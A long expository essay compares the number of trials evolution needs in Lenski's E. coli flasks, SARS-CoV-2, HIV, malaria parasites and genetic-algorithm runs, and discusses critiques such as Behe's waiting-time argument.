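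The ancestor already had most of what it needed to grow on citrate. One of its genes, citT, makes a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is switched on only when there is no oxygen. *Answering Dave Farina on the Lenski Experiment* (2026), an article from the intelligent design outlet Science and Culture Today, says the decisive mutation duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters, which placed a copy of citT next to the switch of a neighbouring gene that is active in oxygen. The first cells able to use citrate this way grew poorly on it. Later mutations, including one affecting the gene dctA, let cells recover a nutrient that they lose when they take in citrate.

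Zachary Blount, Lenski and a colleague asked in 2008 whether the ability to eat citrate came from a rare mutation that could have happened at any time or depended on earlier mutations. They restarted evolution from cells frozen at different points in the population's history. No citrate eaters appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. They appeared 19 times in populations started from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. Even in those populations, the rate was only about one per trillion cell divisions.

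At this rate, a flask that was ready for the change would still take about 2,000 days on average to produce it. By generation 31,500, the 12 flasks had produced a total of 28 trillion cells and only one success, nearly 700 times as many cells as an ordinary beneficial change took. Because there was only one success, the true average could be several times higher or lower.

In 2015, Erik Quandt and colleagues identified one of the earlier mutations, which changed an enzyme called citrate synthase. Selection had favoured it because it helped cells grow on acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose, not because it helped them eat citrate. It also helped the first cells that could grow weakly on citrate to avoid extinction, but it became harmful once cells grew well on citrate.

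### Selecting for citrate directly

In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Scott Minnich and colleagues got *E. coli* to evolve the same ability far more quickly. They grew the bacteria in media with plenty of citrate and little or no other food, and isolated 46 independent mutants that could eat citrate. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and the refinements took no more than about 100. The mutations were of the same kind as in Lenski's flask, and a strain without citT never gained the ability. The team concluded that the change was rare in Lenski's experiment because of the experiment's conditions.

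Blount and Lenski replied that the new experiments were interesting but did not refute their claim. Their claim was about how the ability evolved in a medium where the cells receive glucose every day, and the replays in that medium showed that its evolution depended on the population's history. They had never said that *E. coli* could evolve the ability only once, and researchers had already reported a citrate-eating mutant in 1982.

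The two results are compatible. In Lenski's flasks, a cell that can barely use citrate must keep up with its neighbours while the glucose lasts, and then has only until the next dilution to benefit from the citrate. When citrate is the only food, the same weak ability is a large advantage. However, 12 generations and 31,500 generations are not comparable measures of search effort. Starving cells hardly divide, so a few generations can take many days, and the number of cells tested matters as much as the number of generations.

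People also use the case to argue about whether evolution can build a trait that requires several mutations. The YouTuber Dave Farina says that evolution produced the trait even though none of the changes could have been selected on its own. An article in Science and Culture Today, citing Minnich's team, replies that each step was an improvement. If so, the case doesn't meet Behe's definition of irreducible complexity, as the article says, but it is still a good example of selection assembling a new ability in small steps. However, a step that helps when citrate is the only food may be useless or harmful in Lenski's medium, so Minnich's results don't show whether each step was an improvement there.

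### Easy targets and strong selection

The number of trials also depends on how many different mutations would have the same effect. At the rates above, a particular single-letter change survives its first dilution about once in four years. If any of 100 changes would work, one survives about every two weeks. Breaking a gene is usually easy in this sense, because there are many more ways to disable a protein than to improve it.

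In *Using TraDIS as a complementary approach to long term evolution* (2026), Milner, Sen and colleagues grew five populations of *E. coli* for about five months in a broth that turned from acidic to alkaline each day. All five acquired mutations in or just next to the same two genes, arcA and cytR. In one population, the team found the arcA mutation after 14 days.

They then started again with a library of more than 550,000 mutants, each with a piece of DNA inserted somewhere in its genome, usually disabling a gene. Within five to ten days, selection had picked out some of the same genes and pathways as the long experiment. Much of the time in an ordinary evolution experiment therefore goes into waiting for mutations to arise and become common. The second experiment took few generations, but that count leaves out the variation the researchers had supplied.

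Antibiotics can also make the search very fast. In 2016, Michael Baym, Roy Kishony and colleagues let *E. coli* spread over a 120 by 60 cm plate of jelly with bands of increasing antibiotic concentration. After about ten days, the bacteria could live in roughly a thousand times the dose of trimethoprim that had stopped the original strain. At each border, growth paused until a mutant appeared that could enter the next band. That mutant had fresh food and no competitors, so its advantage was far greater than the few per cent typical of Lenski's flasks. When the first increase in concentration was too large, the bacteria couldn't enter the next band, which fits the earlier point that resistance usually needs a path of workable intermediates.

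Success on the plate depended on position as well as fitness. Some highly resistant mutants arose behind the advancing front and stayed trapped there because less resistant relatives had already taken the space ahead. The thousandfold rise in tolerance isn't comparable with a W of 1.7, because tolerance is measured as a dose and W is a ratio of growth rates.

### How far the flasks represent nature

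Lenski deliberately left out much of what happens in nature. His strain has no plasmids or working viruses to carry genes between cells, and it can't take up loose DNA, as he explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* A wild bacterium may acquire in one step an ability that his bacteria have to evolve by mutation. Other researchers have found citrate-eating *E. coli* in farm animals and elsewhere, and in every case examined, the bacteria had acquired a ready-made transport gene on a plasmid. The figure of 28 trillion cells is therefore for finding the ability without genes from other cells, and we can infer little from it about how long wild bacteria need.

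The environment also hardly changes. If we extend the power law to a billion generations, W reaches only 4.3. That is a plausible guess for bacteria kept in the same flask throughout, but an absurd measure of what a billion generations achieved on Earth, where new foods, hosts and enemies kept creating new ways to improve. Extrapolating from the rapid gains of the first 2,000 generations is equally unsafe, because those gains came from putting a gut bacterium into an unfamiliar flask, where many easy improvements were available.

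Finally, the experiment started with a cell that already had more than 4,000 genes and billions of years of evolution behind it. The figure of 42 billion trials per accepted change is for adjusting a cell that already worked. Finding the first genes for copying DNA or making proteins may have been much harder or easier per step, and we can't learn which by running the experiment on modern *E. coli* for longer.

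## Measuring the efficiency of the search in viruses and malaria parasites

Lenski's bacteria evolved in flasks in one laboratory. A similar calculation is possible for viruses and malaria parasites in the wild, because doctors and health agencies have followed their evolution in hundreds of millions of people. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, has by far the largest genetic record. For HIV and malaria, the most useful evidence is how often drug resistance appears when resistance requires one, two or more mutations.

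### The supply of mutations in SARS-CoV-2

At the peak of an infection, a person carries 10⁹ to 10¹¹ virions, or virus particles. This estimate comes from Sender, Bar-On and colleagues (2021), in *The total number and mass of SARS-CoV-2 virions*, who scaled up measurements on infected macaques to the size of human lungs. Only about one virion in 10,000 counts as an infectious unit, meaning that it can start an infection in a dish of cells. A typical infection produces 3 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁸ infectious units in total. Sender and colleagues then calculate the supply of mutations:

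1. An infected cell produces 10 to 100 infectious units, so it takes three to seven rounds of cell infection to reach the total.
2. The genome has 30,000 letters. At 3 × 10⁻⁶ errors per letter per round, each round adds 0.09 mutations.
3. A single line of descent therefore gains about 0.5 mutations during one person's infection.
4. There are 90,000 possible single-letter changes, so a particular one reaches a new person about once in 200,000 infections.
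5. With 0.3 to 3 million new infections a day, people pass on 10⁵ to 10⁶ new mutations a day worldwide.

Sender and colleagues conclude that every possible single change arises and reaches a new person somewhere every day. This is slightly too strong. If all changes were equally likely, 10⁵ mutations would include only about two-thirds of them, and including them all would take about 1.1 million mutations.

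Some changes are also far more likely than others. Haddox, Angehrn and colleagues (2025), in *The mutation rate of SARS-CoV-2 is highly variable between sites*, used a family tree of about 16 million virus genomes to count how many times each of thousands of probably neutral changes had arisen independently. A typical change from C to T had arisen nearly 1,000 times, and a typical change from C to G fewer than ten times. Common changes therefore reach new people many times a day, while the rarest may take weeks or months to do so once.

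Sender and colleagues had to use an error rate from a mouse coronavirus, and later measurements on SARS-CoV-2 are mostly lower. Palyanov and Palyanova (2023), in *On the space of SARS-CoV-2 genetic sequence variants*, cite a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per letter per round. *The mutational landscape of SARS-CoV-2 provides new insight into viral evolution* (2025) reports about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per passage, but a passage (one transfer to fresh cells) can include several rounds. *Near Neutral Selectionist Theories (NNST) for SARS-CoV-2 suggested by the substitution-mutation ratio* (2026) reports that published rates from cell cultures range from 0.5 to 15 × 10⁻⁶.

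We can check the 0.5 without using any of these rates. *Analysis of the Relationship Between the Charge Increment of the SARS-CoV-2 Spike* gives a pace of about 29 substitutions a year. With about 4.5 days between successive infections, that is 0.36 per infection. The true supply is somewhat higher, because selection removes many harmful mutations before anyone can count them. The lower error rate can also fit this pace if an infection includes more rounds. *Developing an appropriate evolutionary baseline model for the study of SARS-CoV-2* allows for up to 862 rounds a year, or about 11 per infection. At the lower error rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, that would produce 34 mutations a year. The estimate of 10⁵ to 10⁶ new mutations a day is therefore consistent with the newer measurements.

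Combinations of mutations are much rarer than single mutations. Sender and colleagues estimate that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ infectious units exist in the world at any time, and they expect these to include every pair of mutations and "many, though not all" sets of three. If each unit carries an average of 0.5 mutations that arose in its current host, a particular pair should exist in 300 to 30,000 copies, which supports the claim about pairs. A particular set of three should exist in only 0.002 to 0.2 copies, so at most about a sixth of all sets of three exist at once.

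### Trials per accepted change

Palyanov and Palyanova report a genome from 20 June 2023 that differs from the original 2019 sequence by 103 substitutions. It has the most substitutions of any genome in their table, though the average pace they cite would have produced 93. By then, health agencies had confirmed 767.5 million cases. Dividing the trials in those cases by 103 gives very different answers depending on what counts as a trial:

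| Unit of trial | Number in an average infection | Trials per substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | 1 | 7.5 million |
| Infectious unit | 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Virion | 10¹² to 3 × 10¹³ | 7 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²⁰ |

The averages are higher than the figures for a typical infection because a few people with very high viral loads produce most of the virus. Many infections went unrecorded. With 5 billion infections, the upper figure that Sender and colleagues use for the whole pandemic, every entry in the last column would be 6.5 times as large. The choice of unit has a much larger effect and can change the answer by a factor of 3 × 10¹³.

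A chain of only about 280 infections connects the 2019 virus to the 2023 genome, or fewer than three infections per substitution. Nearly all other infections were on side branches that contributed nothing to this genome.

We also can't count all 103 substitutions as improvements. At 0.5 mutations per infection, a line of 280 infections would pick up about 140 mutations if all of them were neutral. Some of the 103 certainly helped the virus, but we can't tell how many from the total alone. If a third did, the number of trials per beneficial change is three times the figure in the table.

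An infectious unit is the closest equivalent of a cell in Lenski's flasks, where an accepted beneficial change took about 42 billion cells. Counted in infectious units, the virus needed at least 17,000 times as many trials. But the cells in a flask all compete with each other, whereas viruses in different people don't compete directly. Most infections start from a single virus genome, so the infection is the better unit for selection between people.

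### Why more mutations did not make the virus adapt faster

The transmission bottleneck is the number of virus genomes that start a new infection. Bendall, Callear and colleagues (2023) estimated it in *Rapid transmission and tight bottlenecks constrain the evolution of highly transmissible SARS-CoV-2* by comparing viruses from members of the same household. They could use 64 possible donor-recipient pairs in which the donor carried more than one version of the virus. The bottleneck was 1 for the Alpha, Delta and Omicron variants and 2 for earlier lineages, but the higher figure was due to a single household. *Viral infection and transmission in a large, well-traced outbreak* also found a bottleneck of 1 in 26 of 29 pairs.

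One early study, *Genomic epidemiology of superspreading events in Austria reveals mutational dynamics*, instead put the bottleneck at about 1,000 virions. Later estimates are far lower, and *Genomic epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2 under an elimination strategy in Hong Kong* cites one to three for Austria and one to eight for the United Kingdom. Sequencing errors are a likely reason for high estimates, because the same error in donor and recipient looks like a shared variant. The method can also underestimate the bottleneck, because if a donor's viruses are all identical, a thousand of them can cross and still look like one. Bendall and colleagues point out that the genetic effect is the same whether one virus crosses or a thousand identical ones do, since no variety reaches the new host.

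The size of the bottleneck strongly affects selection. Suppose a useful mutation doubles its share of the virus in one person from 1 to 2 per cent. With a bottleneck of 1,000, the next person would almost certainly have received the mutation even without the doubling. With a bottleneck of 1, the doubling raises the mutation's chance of being passed on from 1 to 2 per cent, so it is still usually lost at transmission.

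Infections are also too short for selection to change the virus much before it spreads to the next person. *Patterns of within-host genetic diversity in SARS-CoV-2* (Tonkin-Hill, Martincorena and colleagues, 2021) found that two virus genomes from the same sample differed on average by only 0.83 mutations. In 43 people who gave more than one sample, the majority version of the virus never changed. *Within-host diversity of SARS-CoV-2 lineages and effect of vaccination* (Gu, Quadeer and colleagues, 2022) found no significant sign that immunity from vaccines drove the virus's evolution within single infections. Immunity can still select strongly between people, by affecting which viruses infect the next person.

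The bottleneck matters even more for combinations of mutations. Thousands of copies of the virus with a particular pair of mutations may exist worldwide, but they are scattered among people who carry mostly the ordinary virus. At 0.3 to 3 million infections a day, a particular pair starts a new infection only about once in 30 to 300 years if both mutations have to arise in the same person and be passed on together. The wait can be much shorter if the first mutation spreads and the second arises in a later host.

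This route is hard to follow if the first mutation is harmful by itself. *Characterization of the heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 fitness dynamics via graph representation learning* (2026) is based on a computer model of part of the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. It concludes that groups of mutations working together let the virus escape immunity and remain infectious. This evidence of epistasis is indirect and covers only one region of one protein.

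Changing immunity had a more visible effect. Sender and colleagues give the example of E484K, a single-letter change that alters the spike protein and helps the virus evade antibodies. At a rate of one in 200,000 infections, this mutation should have newly arisen and been passed on about 400 times in the roughly 80 million confirmed cases of 2020. It became common only late that year, in variants that spread where many people had already been infected. *A public health perspective of SARS-CoV-2 evolution and surveillance strategies in Germany* (2025) likewise reports that few changes to the virus's proteins became fixed in the first year and many more did later. The mutation arose long before it was of much use, because most people in 2020 had no antibodies to evade.

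### Infections that last for months

In a few people, often with weakened immune systems, the virus persists for months, so selection can act for many rounds with no bottleneck between hosts. *Adaptive evolution of SARS-CoV-2 during a persistent infection for 521 days* (2025) found that 50 positions changed in one patient, or 2.87 a month. That is only slightly faster than the rate of about 2.4 a month when the virus passes from person to person. The greater difference is that selection acted for 17 months without interruption.

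Tran Kiem, Kistler and colleagues (2026), in *SARS-CoV-2 saltational events are recurrent and trace to persistent human infections*, searched 4.4 million genomes for sudden jumps of many mutations. The jumps were rare but kept happening, and their mutations closely matched the pattern seen in persistent infections. However, transmission after the first month appeared to be rare in a British study of 576 persistent infections, which Abene (2025) describes in *Persistent SARS-CoV-2 Infections in the Community Show Fast Within-Host Change*. Even so, one long infection may contribute more to the virus's adaptation than millions of short ones, though long infections make up almost none of a worldwide count of trials.

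### Is the virus running out of improvements?

In Lenski's flasks, later improvements added less fitness than early ones. Liu (2025), in *Is SARS-CoV-2 facing constraints in its adaptive evolution?*, argues that SARS-CoV-2 has also reached limits, and that the accumulation of fixed mutations levelled off after the JN.1 group of variants emerged in late 2023. Lei, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic-epidemiological analysis of 15 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes reveals accelerated fitness gain*, conclude the opposite from data up to May 2025.

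Lei and colleagues estimate fitness from how quickly each lineage displaced its competitors. Fitness rose roughly in a straight line from 2021 to 2025, and the JN.1 lineages gained it about 1.9 times as fast as their predecessors. The JN.1 spike protein gained 0.128 amino acid changes a week, about seven a year, faster than in XBB, the previously dominant group. Changes in the other proteins slowed to 0.052 a week. The combined rate of 0.18 a week is below the peak of 0.25 before Omicron, so Liu is right about a slowdown in the genome as a whole, but the spike protein shows no plateau.

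One of the figures in favour of acceleration is wrong. Lei and colleagues report that newly fixed spike mutations rose from 1.55 a month in the early Omicron period to 1.67 a month in the JN.1 period. By their own dates, the early Omicron period lasted 24 months, not 27, so its 42 mutations come to 1.75 a month, which is higher than the JN.1 rate. The fitness estimates don't depend on this count, but they do depend on sequencing, which fell from about 131,000 genomes a week in 2023 to about 3,160 in 2025.

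The contrast with the flasks makes sense if immunity keeps changing the fitness landscape. Each wave leaves many people immune to the version that infected them, which gives an advantage to versions that look different. Since Omicron, newly fixed spike mutations have been concentrated in the regions that the immune system recognises most often. A steady rise in this kind of fitness measures success against human immunity at the time, and doesn't show that the virus is steadily getting better at copying itself.

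### HIV and combinations of drugs

HIV treatment is a good test of how many mutations a search can find at once. In 1996, Alan Perelson and colleagues estimated that an untreated patient produces about 10¹⁰ HIV virus particles a day. In 1995, Louis Mansky and Howard Temin had measured 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ errors per letter of the genome per round of infection. Each letter can change into three others, so the chance of one particular change is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The chance of two particular changes in the same round is the square of this number, and the chance of three is its cube.

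HIV mutates mainly when it copies its genome into a newly infected cell. Most virions never infect a cell, so newly infected cells are the better count of trials. There are perhaps 10⁷ to 10⁸ of them a day. The table uses the higher figure and shows for comparison what happens if we count virions:

| Particular changes in one round | Expected with 10⁸ infected cells a day | Expected with 10¹⁰ virions a day |
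|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 a day | 110,000 a day |
| 2 | one every 78 days | 1.3 a day |
| 3 | one every 19,000 years | one every 190 years |

HIV often needs only one mutation to resist a drug, and that mutation arises almost immediately. In 1995, Xiping Wei and colleagues reported that drug-resistant virus had almost completely replaced the original in patients' blood after two weeks of treatment. High-level resistance to zidovudine, the first HIV drug, takes several mutations and usually develops over months. Each mutation benefits the virus while the patient takes the drug, so the mutations can accumulate one at a time.

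In a trial that Roy Gulick and colleagues published in 1997, patients with HIV took indinavir, zidovudine with lamivudine, or all three drugs. After 24 weeks, the virus had fallen below 500 copies per millilitre of blood in 28 of 31 patients on all three drugs, 12 of 28 on indinavir alone, and none of 30 on zidovudine with lamivudine. All the patients had taken zidovudine before, so many already carried virus with some resistance to it.

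This result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of mutations, because three drugs also suppress the virus more strongly and so reduce the number of trials. The follow-up is a better test. Patients who had started with only some of the drugs and added the rest later did much worse than those who started all three together, although both groups ended up on the same combination. Adding drugs one at a time lets the virus evolve resistance to each in turn. Missed doses can have a similar effect, since one drug may stay in the body after the others have gone.

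The table leaves out mutants that existed before treatment. In the absence of the drug, selection removes carriers of resistance mutations, but new mutations keep replacing them. If each mutation lowers fitness by 1 per cent, about 110,000 of 10⁸ infected cells would carry a particular single mutation, 130 a particular pair, and 0.15 a particular set of three. If each lowers it by 10 per cent, the figures are 11,000, 1.3 and 0.00015. Two-drug resistance may therefore exist before treatment starts, while three-drug resistance is unlikely to unless its mutations reduce fitness very little.

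HIV also shows that the effective population size can be a misleading guide to how many new mutants a population produces. In 1997, Andrew Leigh Brown estimated from the virus's genetic diversity that this size is only about 1,000 within a patient. If only 1,000 cells were infected in each generation of about two days, a particular mutation would take roughly six months to arise, yet resistant virus can take over in two weeks. Diversity reflects a long history of selection and chance, including past sweeps that removed variation, so the number of infected cells is a better guide to how many new mutants arise in a given week.

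### Chloroquine resistance in malaria

Chloroquine was the main malaria drug for decades after the Second World War. In 2004 the malaria researcher Nicholas White noted that resistance to it had arisen fewer than ten times in 50 years in *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite. He estimated the chance at about one in 10²⁰ parasite multiplications. At that rate, ten origins in 50 years imply 10²¹ parasites. If there were 300 million infections a year, each would have had about 7 × 10¹⁰ parasites, which is a plausible number. The estimate is accurate to within about a factor of ten at best.

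Behe's waiting time for humans relied on this figure. He also used it to argue that a feature requiring two steps, each as improbable as chloroquine resistance, would take 10⁴⁰ organisms, probably more than have ever lived. He inferred that evolution can't build such features. The cell biologist Kenneth Miller replied in *Nature* that Behe had left out cumulative selection and calculated the probability of one exact result specified in advance.

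One reason for the low rate may be that most resistant mutants die out. A single-letter change is enough for resistance to atovaquone, another malaria drug, and arises in roughly one parasite in 10⁹, but White puts the chance of atovaquone resistance at one in 10¹². On these figures, only about one mutant in a thousand leads to detected resistance. The others may arise in people who aren't taking the drug, or die out before a mosquito picks them up.

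The number of useful trials also depends on where the parasites live. Africa has had most of the world's falciparum malaria, but chloroquine resistance arose in South-East Asia and South America in the late 1950s. The Asian form reached East Africa only in the late 1970s. If every parasite counted equally as a trial, Africa should have produced resistance first. Many Africans have partial immunity and carry parasites without falling ill or taking drugs, so a resistant mutant there often had no advantage.

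In 2014, Robert Summers, Rowena Martin and colleagues provided the most direct evidence about the route to chloroquine resistance. Resistance depends mainly on a transport protein that moves chloroquine away from where it harms the parasite. Resistant parasites in different regions carry between four and ten mutations in this protein. The team compared more than 100 versions and found that at least two mutations were needed for the protein to transport any measurable amount of chloroquine, while as few as four gave full activity. There were several routes, in two main groups, but the mutations had to come in a particular order to avoid losing activity.

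Behe took the need for two mutations as confirmation of his argument, and he has a case, because no single mutation that the team tested gave the protein measurable activity. Selection for chloroquine transport therefore can't explain the first step. But his critics are right that once a parasite has two suitable mutations, later ones can improve its resistance one by one.

We can use White's figure in a rough calculation to learn about that first step. If two particular mutations each arise in one parasite in 10⁹, both arise together in one in 10¹⁸. If the first instead arises alone and lowers fitness by 10 per cent, its line includes about ten parasites on average. The second mutation then has ten chances to arise, so double mutants appear once in 10¹⁷ parasites. If one double mutant in a thousand succeeds, as for atovaquone, resistance appears once in 10²⁰ parasites. If the first mutation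 were neutral, resistance would be about 3,000 times as common, according to the waiting-time formula for pairs.

The 10 per cent is an assumption, and other combinations of disadvantages and losses would fit equally well. However, there is good evidence that resistance carries some disadvantage. Malawi stopped using chloroquine in 1993, and parasites that the drug could kill largely replaced the resistant ones within about a decade. A harmful first step would help to explain why the resistance was so rare.

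The argument about 10⁴⁰ organisms fails for a different reason. If the first feature is useful, it can spread through the whole population, and the second then needs about 10²⁰ more organisms, for a total of about 2 × 10²⁰. Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if both features have to appear together, and we can't tell from chloroquine resistance how often they do.

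## Comparing natural selection with genetic algorithms and evolution strategies

The trial counts for bacteria, viruses and malaria parasites depend on estimates of how many individuals lived, but in a computer program we can record every trial and repeat the search with one thing changed. Programs modelled on natural selection are therefore a good way to test claims about how many trials a blind search needs, provided we know how they differ from natural selection itself.

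### The loop of a genetic algorithm

Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1998), in *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, describe a genetic algorithm with no recombination:

1. Create M random strings of ones and zeros.
2. Score every string.
3. Stop if one of them has the top score.
4. Draw M parents, with each string's chance proportional to its score.
5. Copy the parents, flipping each digit with a small probability q.
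6. Go back to step 2 with the copies.

In one of their tests, with 64 digits, M = 200 and q = 0.006, the average run took about 500,000 trials, or 2,500 generations. Step 4 follows the replicator equation on average, and step 5 is mutation. Most other features differ from nature:

| | This program | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 200 strings | 5 to 500 million cells in one of Lenski's flasks |
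| Generations | about 2,500 | over 80,000 in the flasks, 1.5 to 760 billion on the human line |
| New mutations per copy | 0.38 | about 0.003 in bacteria, 60 to 70 in a human child |
| Score | a function the programmer fixed in advance | surviving offspring, which depend on competitors and surroundings |
| Encoding | digits that the score reads directly | DNA, which acts through a whole living organism |
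| Ecology | none | food, parasites and prey, many of which also evolve |
| End | when a string has the top score | none |

The encoding alone can change the number of generations a search takes by a factor of a hundred. Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, evolved programs that sort lists of numbers, with 20 programs per generation. When the programs could use a ready-made loop and a ready-made "compare and swap" statement, the median run took 242 generations. When they had to build both from simpler statements, the median run took 34,934.

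The scoring function matters even more. Culberson, in *On the Futility of Blind Search*, imagines an opponent who makes up a random score each time the program tests a new string. No strategy can do better than any other against this opponent, so every algorithm, averaged over all possible scoring functions, is as slow as trying the strings in random order. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem. If every string of 100 binary digits has a different score, an algorithm that tries 1,000 strings finds the best one on only about 8 in 10²⁸ of the possible functions.

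Culberson concludes that the fact that life evolved doesn't mean genetic search is efficient for all problems. The theorem isn't an argument against evolution, because real fitness landscapes aren't random samples of all possible functions. On real landscapes, a mutant usually has about the same fitness as its parent. Run times therefore depend on both the method and the landscape.

### Run times on the easiest hill

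The standard easy landscape is OneMax, where a string's score is its number of ones. The basic hill climber from the first section flips each of the string's n digits with probability 1/n and keeps the new string unless its score is lower.

*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) derives the algorithm's run time from its progress per try. If s digits are still wrong, the chance of correcting one of them and changing nothing else is at least s/(en), so the next improvement takes at most en/s tries on average. For n = 100, this upper limit is about 5 tries when 50 digits are wrong and 272 when only one is. The waits add up to roughly en ln n, or 1,250 tries, slightly below the limit of 1,335 given in the first section.

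Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, proved a more exact formula. With the constants that *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives, the average is

en ln n − 1.89n + 1.36 ln n + 0.60

which is 1,069 tries for 100 digits. Single runs vary a lot. The limiting distribution that Hwang and colleagues derive implies a standard deviation of about 350 tries.

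About 37 per cent of the tries are exact copies of the parent. A program that skips them needs only about 680.

The figure of en ln n tries applies to a landscape where every digit helps independently, though people sometimes use it for evolutionary search in general. Hwang and colleagues mention functions on which the same hill climber takes around nⁿ tries. For 100 digits that is 10²⁰⁰, far more than the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) needed to check every string.

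Recombination can speed up the climb even on OneMax. Suppose a mutation corrects one digit and spoils another. The score stays the same, and a hill climber can keep only one of the two strings. A population can keep both, and recombination can then take the right digit from each. Sudholt (2014) proves in *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* that this at least halves the leading term, from en ln n to (e/2)n ln n. His proof covers programs that always keep their best strings and break ties in favor of strings with fewer duplicates.

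Without those safeguards, a genetic algorithm can fail completely. Sudholt reports that the Simple GA, a classic version in which parents reproduce in proportion to their scores, needs exponential time on OneMax. When most strings have 60 correct digits out of 100, a string with 61 gets only 1.7 per cent more offspring, while mutation at a rate of 1/n spoils 0.2 more digits per copy than it corrects. The proof only covers populations up to roughly the fourth root of n, which is 100 strings for a genome of 100 million digits, so it doesn't apply to most natural populations.

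### Running a natural population as an algorithm

Paixão, Sudholt and colleagues (2015), in *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution*, a team that included Jorge Pérez Heredia, worked in the opposite direction. They took a standard model from population genetics and analysed its run time. In this model, mutations are so rare that each one spreads or dies out before the next arises. The population therefore has a single genotype most of the time, and the model works like a hill climber with a different rule for accepting changes. A mutant whose score differs by Δf takes over with probability

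(1 − e^(−2βΔf))/(1 − e^(−2NβΔf))

where N is the population size and β is the strength of selection per unit of score. This is Kimura's formula. With β = 0.01, a large population accepts an improvement of one digit about 2 per cent of the time, which is the familiar 2s. It also accepts some harmful changes.

The team proved that the run time on OneMax is at most proportional to (n ln n)/β if Nβ is at least ½ ln(11n). If Nβ is below ½ ln n by any constant factor, the run time is exponential.

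We can see why from the version that changes one digit at a time. There, the population is e^(2(N − 1)β) times as likely to accept an improvement as to accept its reversal. In the long run, each digit is right with those odds. For β = 0.01:

- With N = 350 the odds are 1,075 to 1, so a string of 100 digits has on average only 0.09 wrong digits.
- With N = 150 the odds are 20 to 1, so about 5 per cent of the digits are wrong at any time. A string of 100 digits is still completely right 0.7 per cent of the time. For a string of 10,000 digits, the chance is about 10⁻²¹⁵.

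The population of 150 has stopped making progress because it loses old improvements through drift as fast as it gains new ones. It isn't stuck on a local peak, since OneMax has none. The population size needed grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, so 580 individuals are enough for 10,000 digits.

The population of 350 needs about 23,000 mutations to get 100 digits right. That is about 20 times as many tries as the basic hill climber needs, mainly because 98 per cent of the population's useful mutations die out by chance. Each try here is a mutation, so we have to divide the model's run time by the mutation rate to compare it with the trial counts for bacteria, which are counts of organisms. If one birth in 100,000 has a mutation, 23,000 mutations take 2.3 billion births.

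The natural rule has advantages on other landscapes. Paixão and colleagues studied a cliff where the hill climber must change d particular digits at once to make progress, which takes about n^d tries for a string of n digits. A population can go down into the valley and up the other side. This is faster by a factor that grows exponentially with d, but the team calls the advantage moderate because n^d grows much faster for long strings. A population also accepts large improvements more often than small ones. On one function the team chose to illustrate this, the population follows the steepest slope and finishes in reasonable time, while the hill climber, which treats all improvements alike, needs exponential time.

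### Implicit parallelism and the Royal Road

John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms, argued in 1975 that they search far more than the number of trials suggests. A schema is a pattern such as 1\*1\*, which covers every four-digit binary string with ones in the first and third places. The string 1011 fits 16 schemata, since each digit can be fixed or left open, so scoring it gives some evidence about all 16. Holland estimated that a population of M strings usefully processes about M³ schemata in each generation, or 8 million for M = 200. He called this implicit parallelism.

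Under Holland's schema theorem, a schema whose members score above average becomes more common in proportion to its advantage, minus the losses when mutation and recombination break it up.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that one trial provides the information of several. Scoring 200 strings produces only 200 numbers, and the averages for 8 million schemata are all calculated from them, so they can't be 8 million separate results. Culberson adds that a similar theorem holds for any other way of sorting strings into overlapping groups, and there are astronomically many such ways. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect Holland's groups to be the useful ones for a particular problem.

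In the early 1990s, Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland designed the Royal Road functions to show the benefit of recombination. The best-known one divides a string of 64 digits into eight blocks of eight, and a block adds to the score only when all its digits are ones. The researchers expected a genetic algorithm to find different blocks in different strings and then combine them.

A simple hill climber needed about 6,200 evaluations on average, compared with about 61,000 for the genetic algorithm. The hill climber flipped one random digit at a time and kept the result unless the score fell.

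The hill climber's result is easy to check. Reaching eight ones in a block takes about 301 random flips within that block. One flip in eight falls in a given block, so a block takes about 2,410 flips overall. The last of the eight blocks to finish takes 2.72 times as long as the average one, so completing all eight takes about 6,550 flips.

Mitchell's team attributed the genetic algorithm's poor performance to hitchhiking. When a string with a complete block spreads, its wrong digits elsewhere spread with it, and the population loses the variety it needs to build the other blocks. They calculated that an ideal genetic algorithm, which kept every complete block and redrew everything else, would need only about 700 evaluations. This ideal algorithm works like Arthur's combination lock, with blocks in place of wheels. Recombination could therefore give a large advantage on this landscape, but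 the real algorithm did not achieve it.

Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's test with 500,000 trials used a related function, in which blocks count only if they are completed from left to right. The same calculation for the hill climber gives 8 × 2,410, or about 19,000 tries. They had chosen the population size and mutation rate to suit the problem, but selection was so weak that their program often found the best string and then lost it.

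They left out recombination, which they believed would help only marginally. Sudholt later found in experiments that it sped up the search on Royal Road functions in programs that keep their best strings and protect variety. Both can be right, because the benefit depends on whether the population keeps different partial solutions long enough to combine them. Neither position supports multiplying the number of trials by the number of schemata.

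### Avida and the stepping stones

The programs described so far all work on strings scored by a simple formula. Avida is closer to biology because its organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for space and processing time. Grimmer contrasts platforms like Avida with most work in evolutionary computation, where researchers try to solve engineering problems and often leave out features of real evolution that make this harder.

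In 2003, Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used Avida to test whether complex functions can evolve from simpler ones. They started 50 populations, each with room for 3,600 organisms, from an ancestor that was 50 instructions long and could only copy itself. Avida had 26 kinds of instruction, so about 6 × 10⁷⁰ programs of that length were possible.

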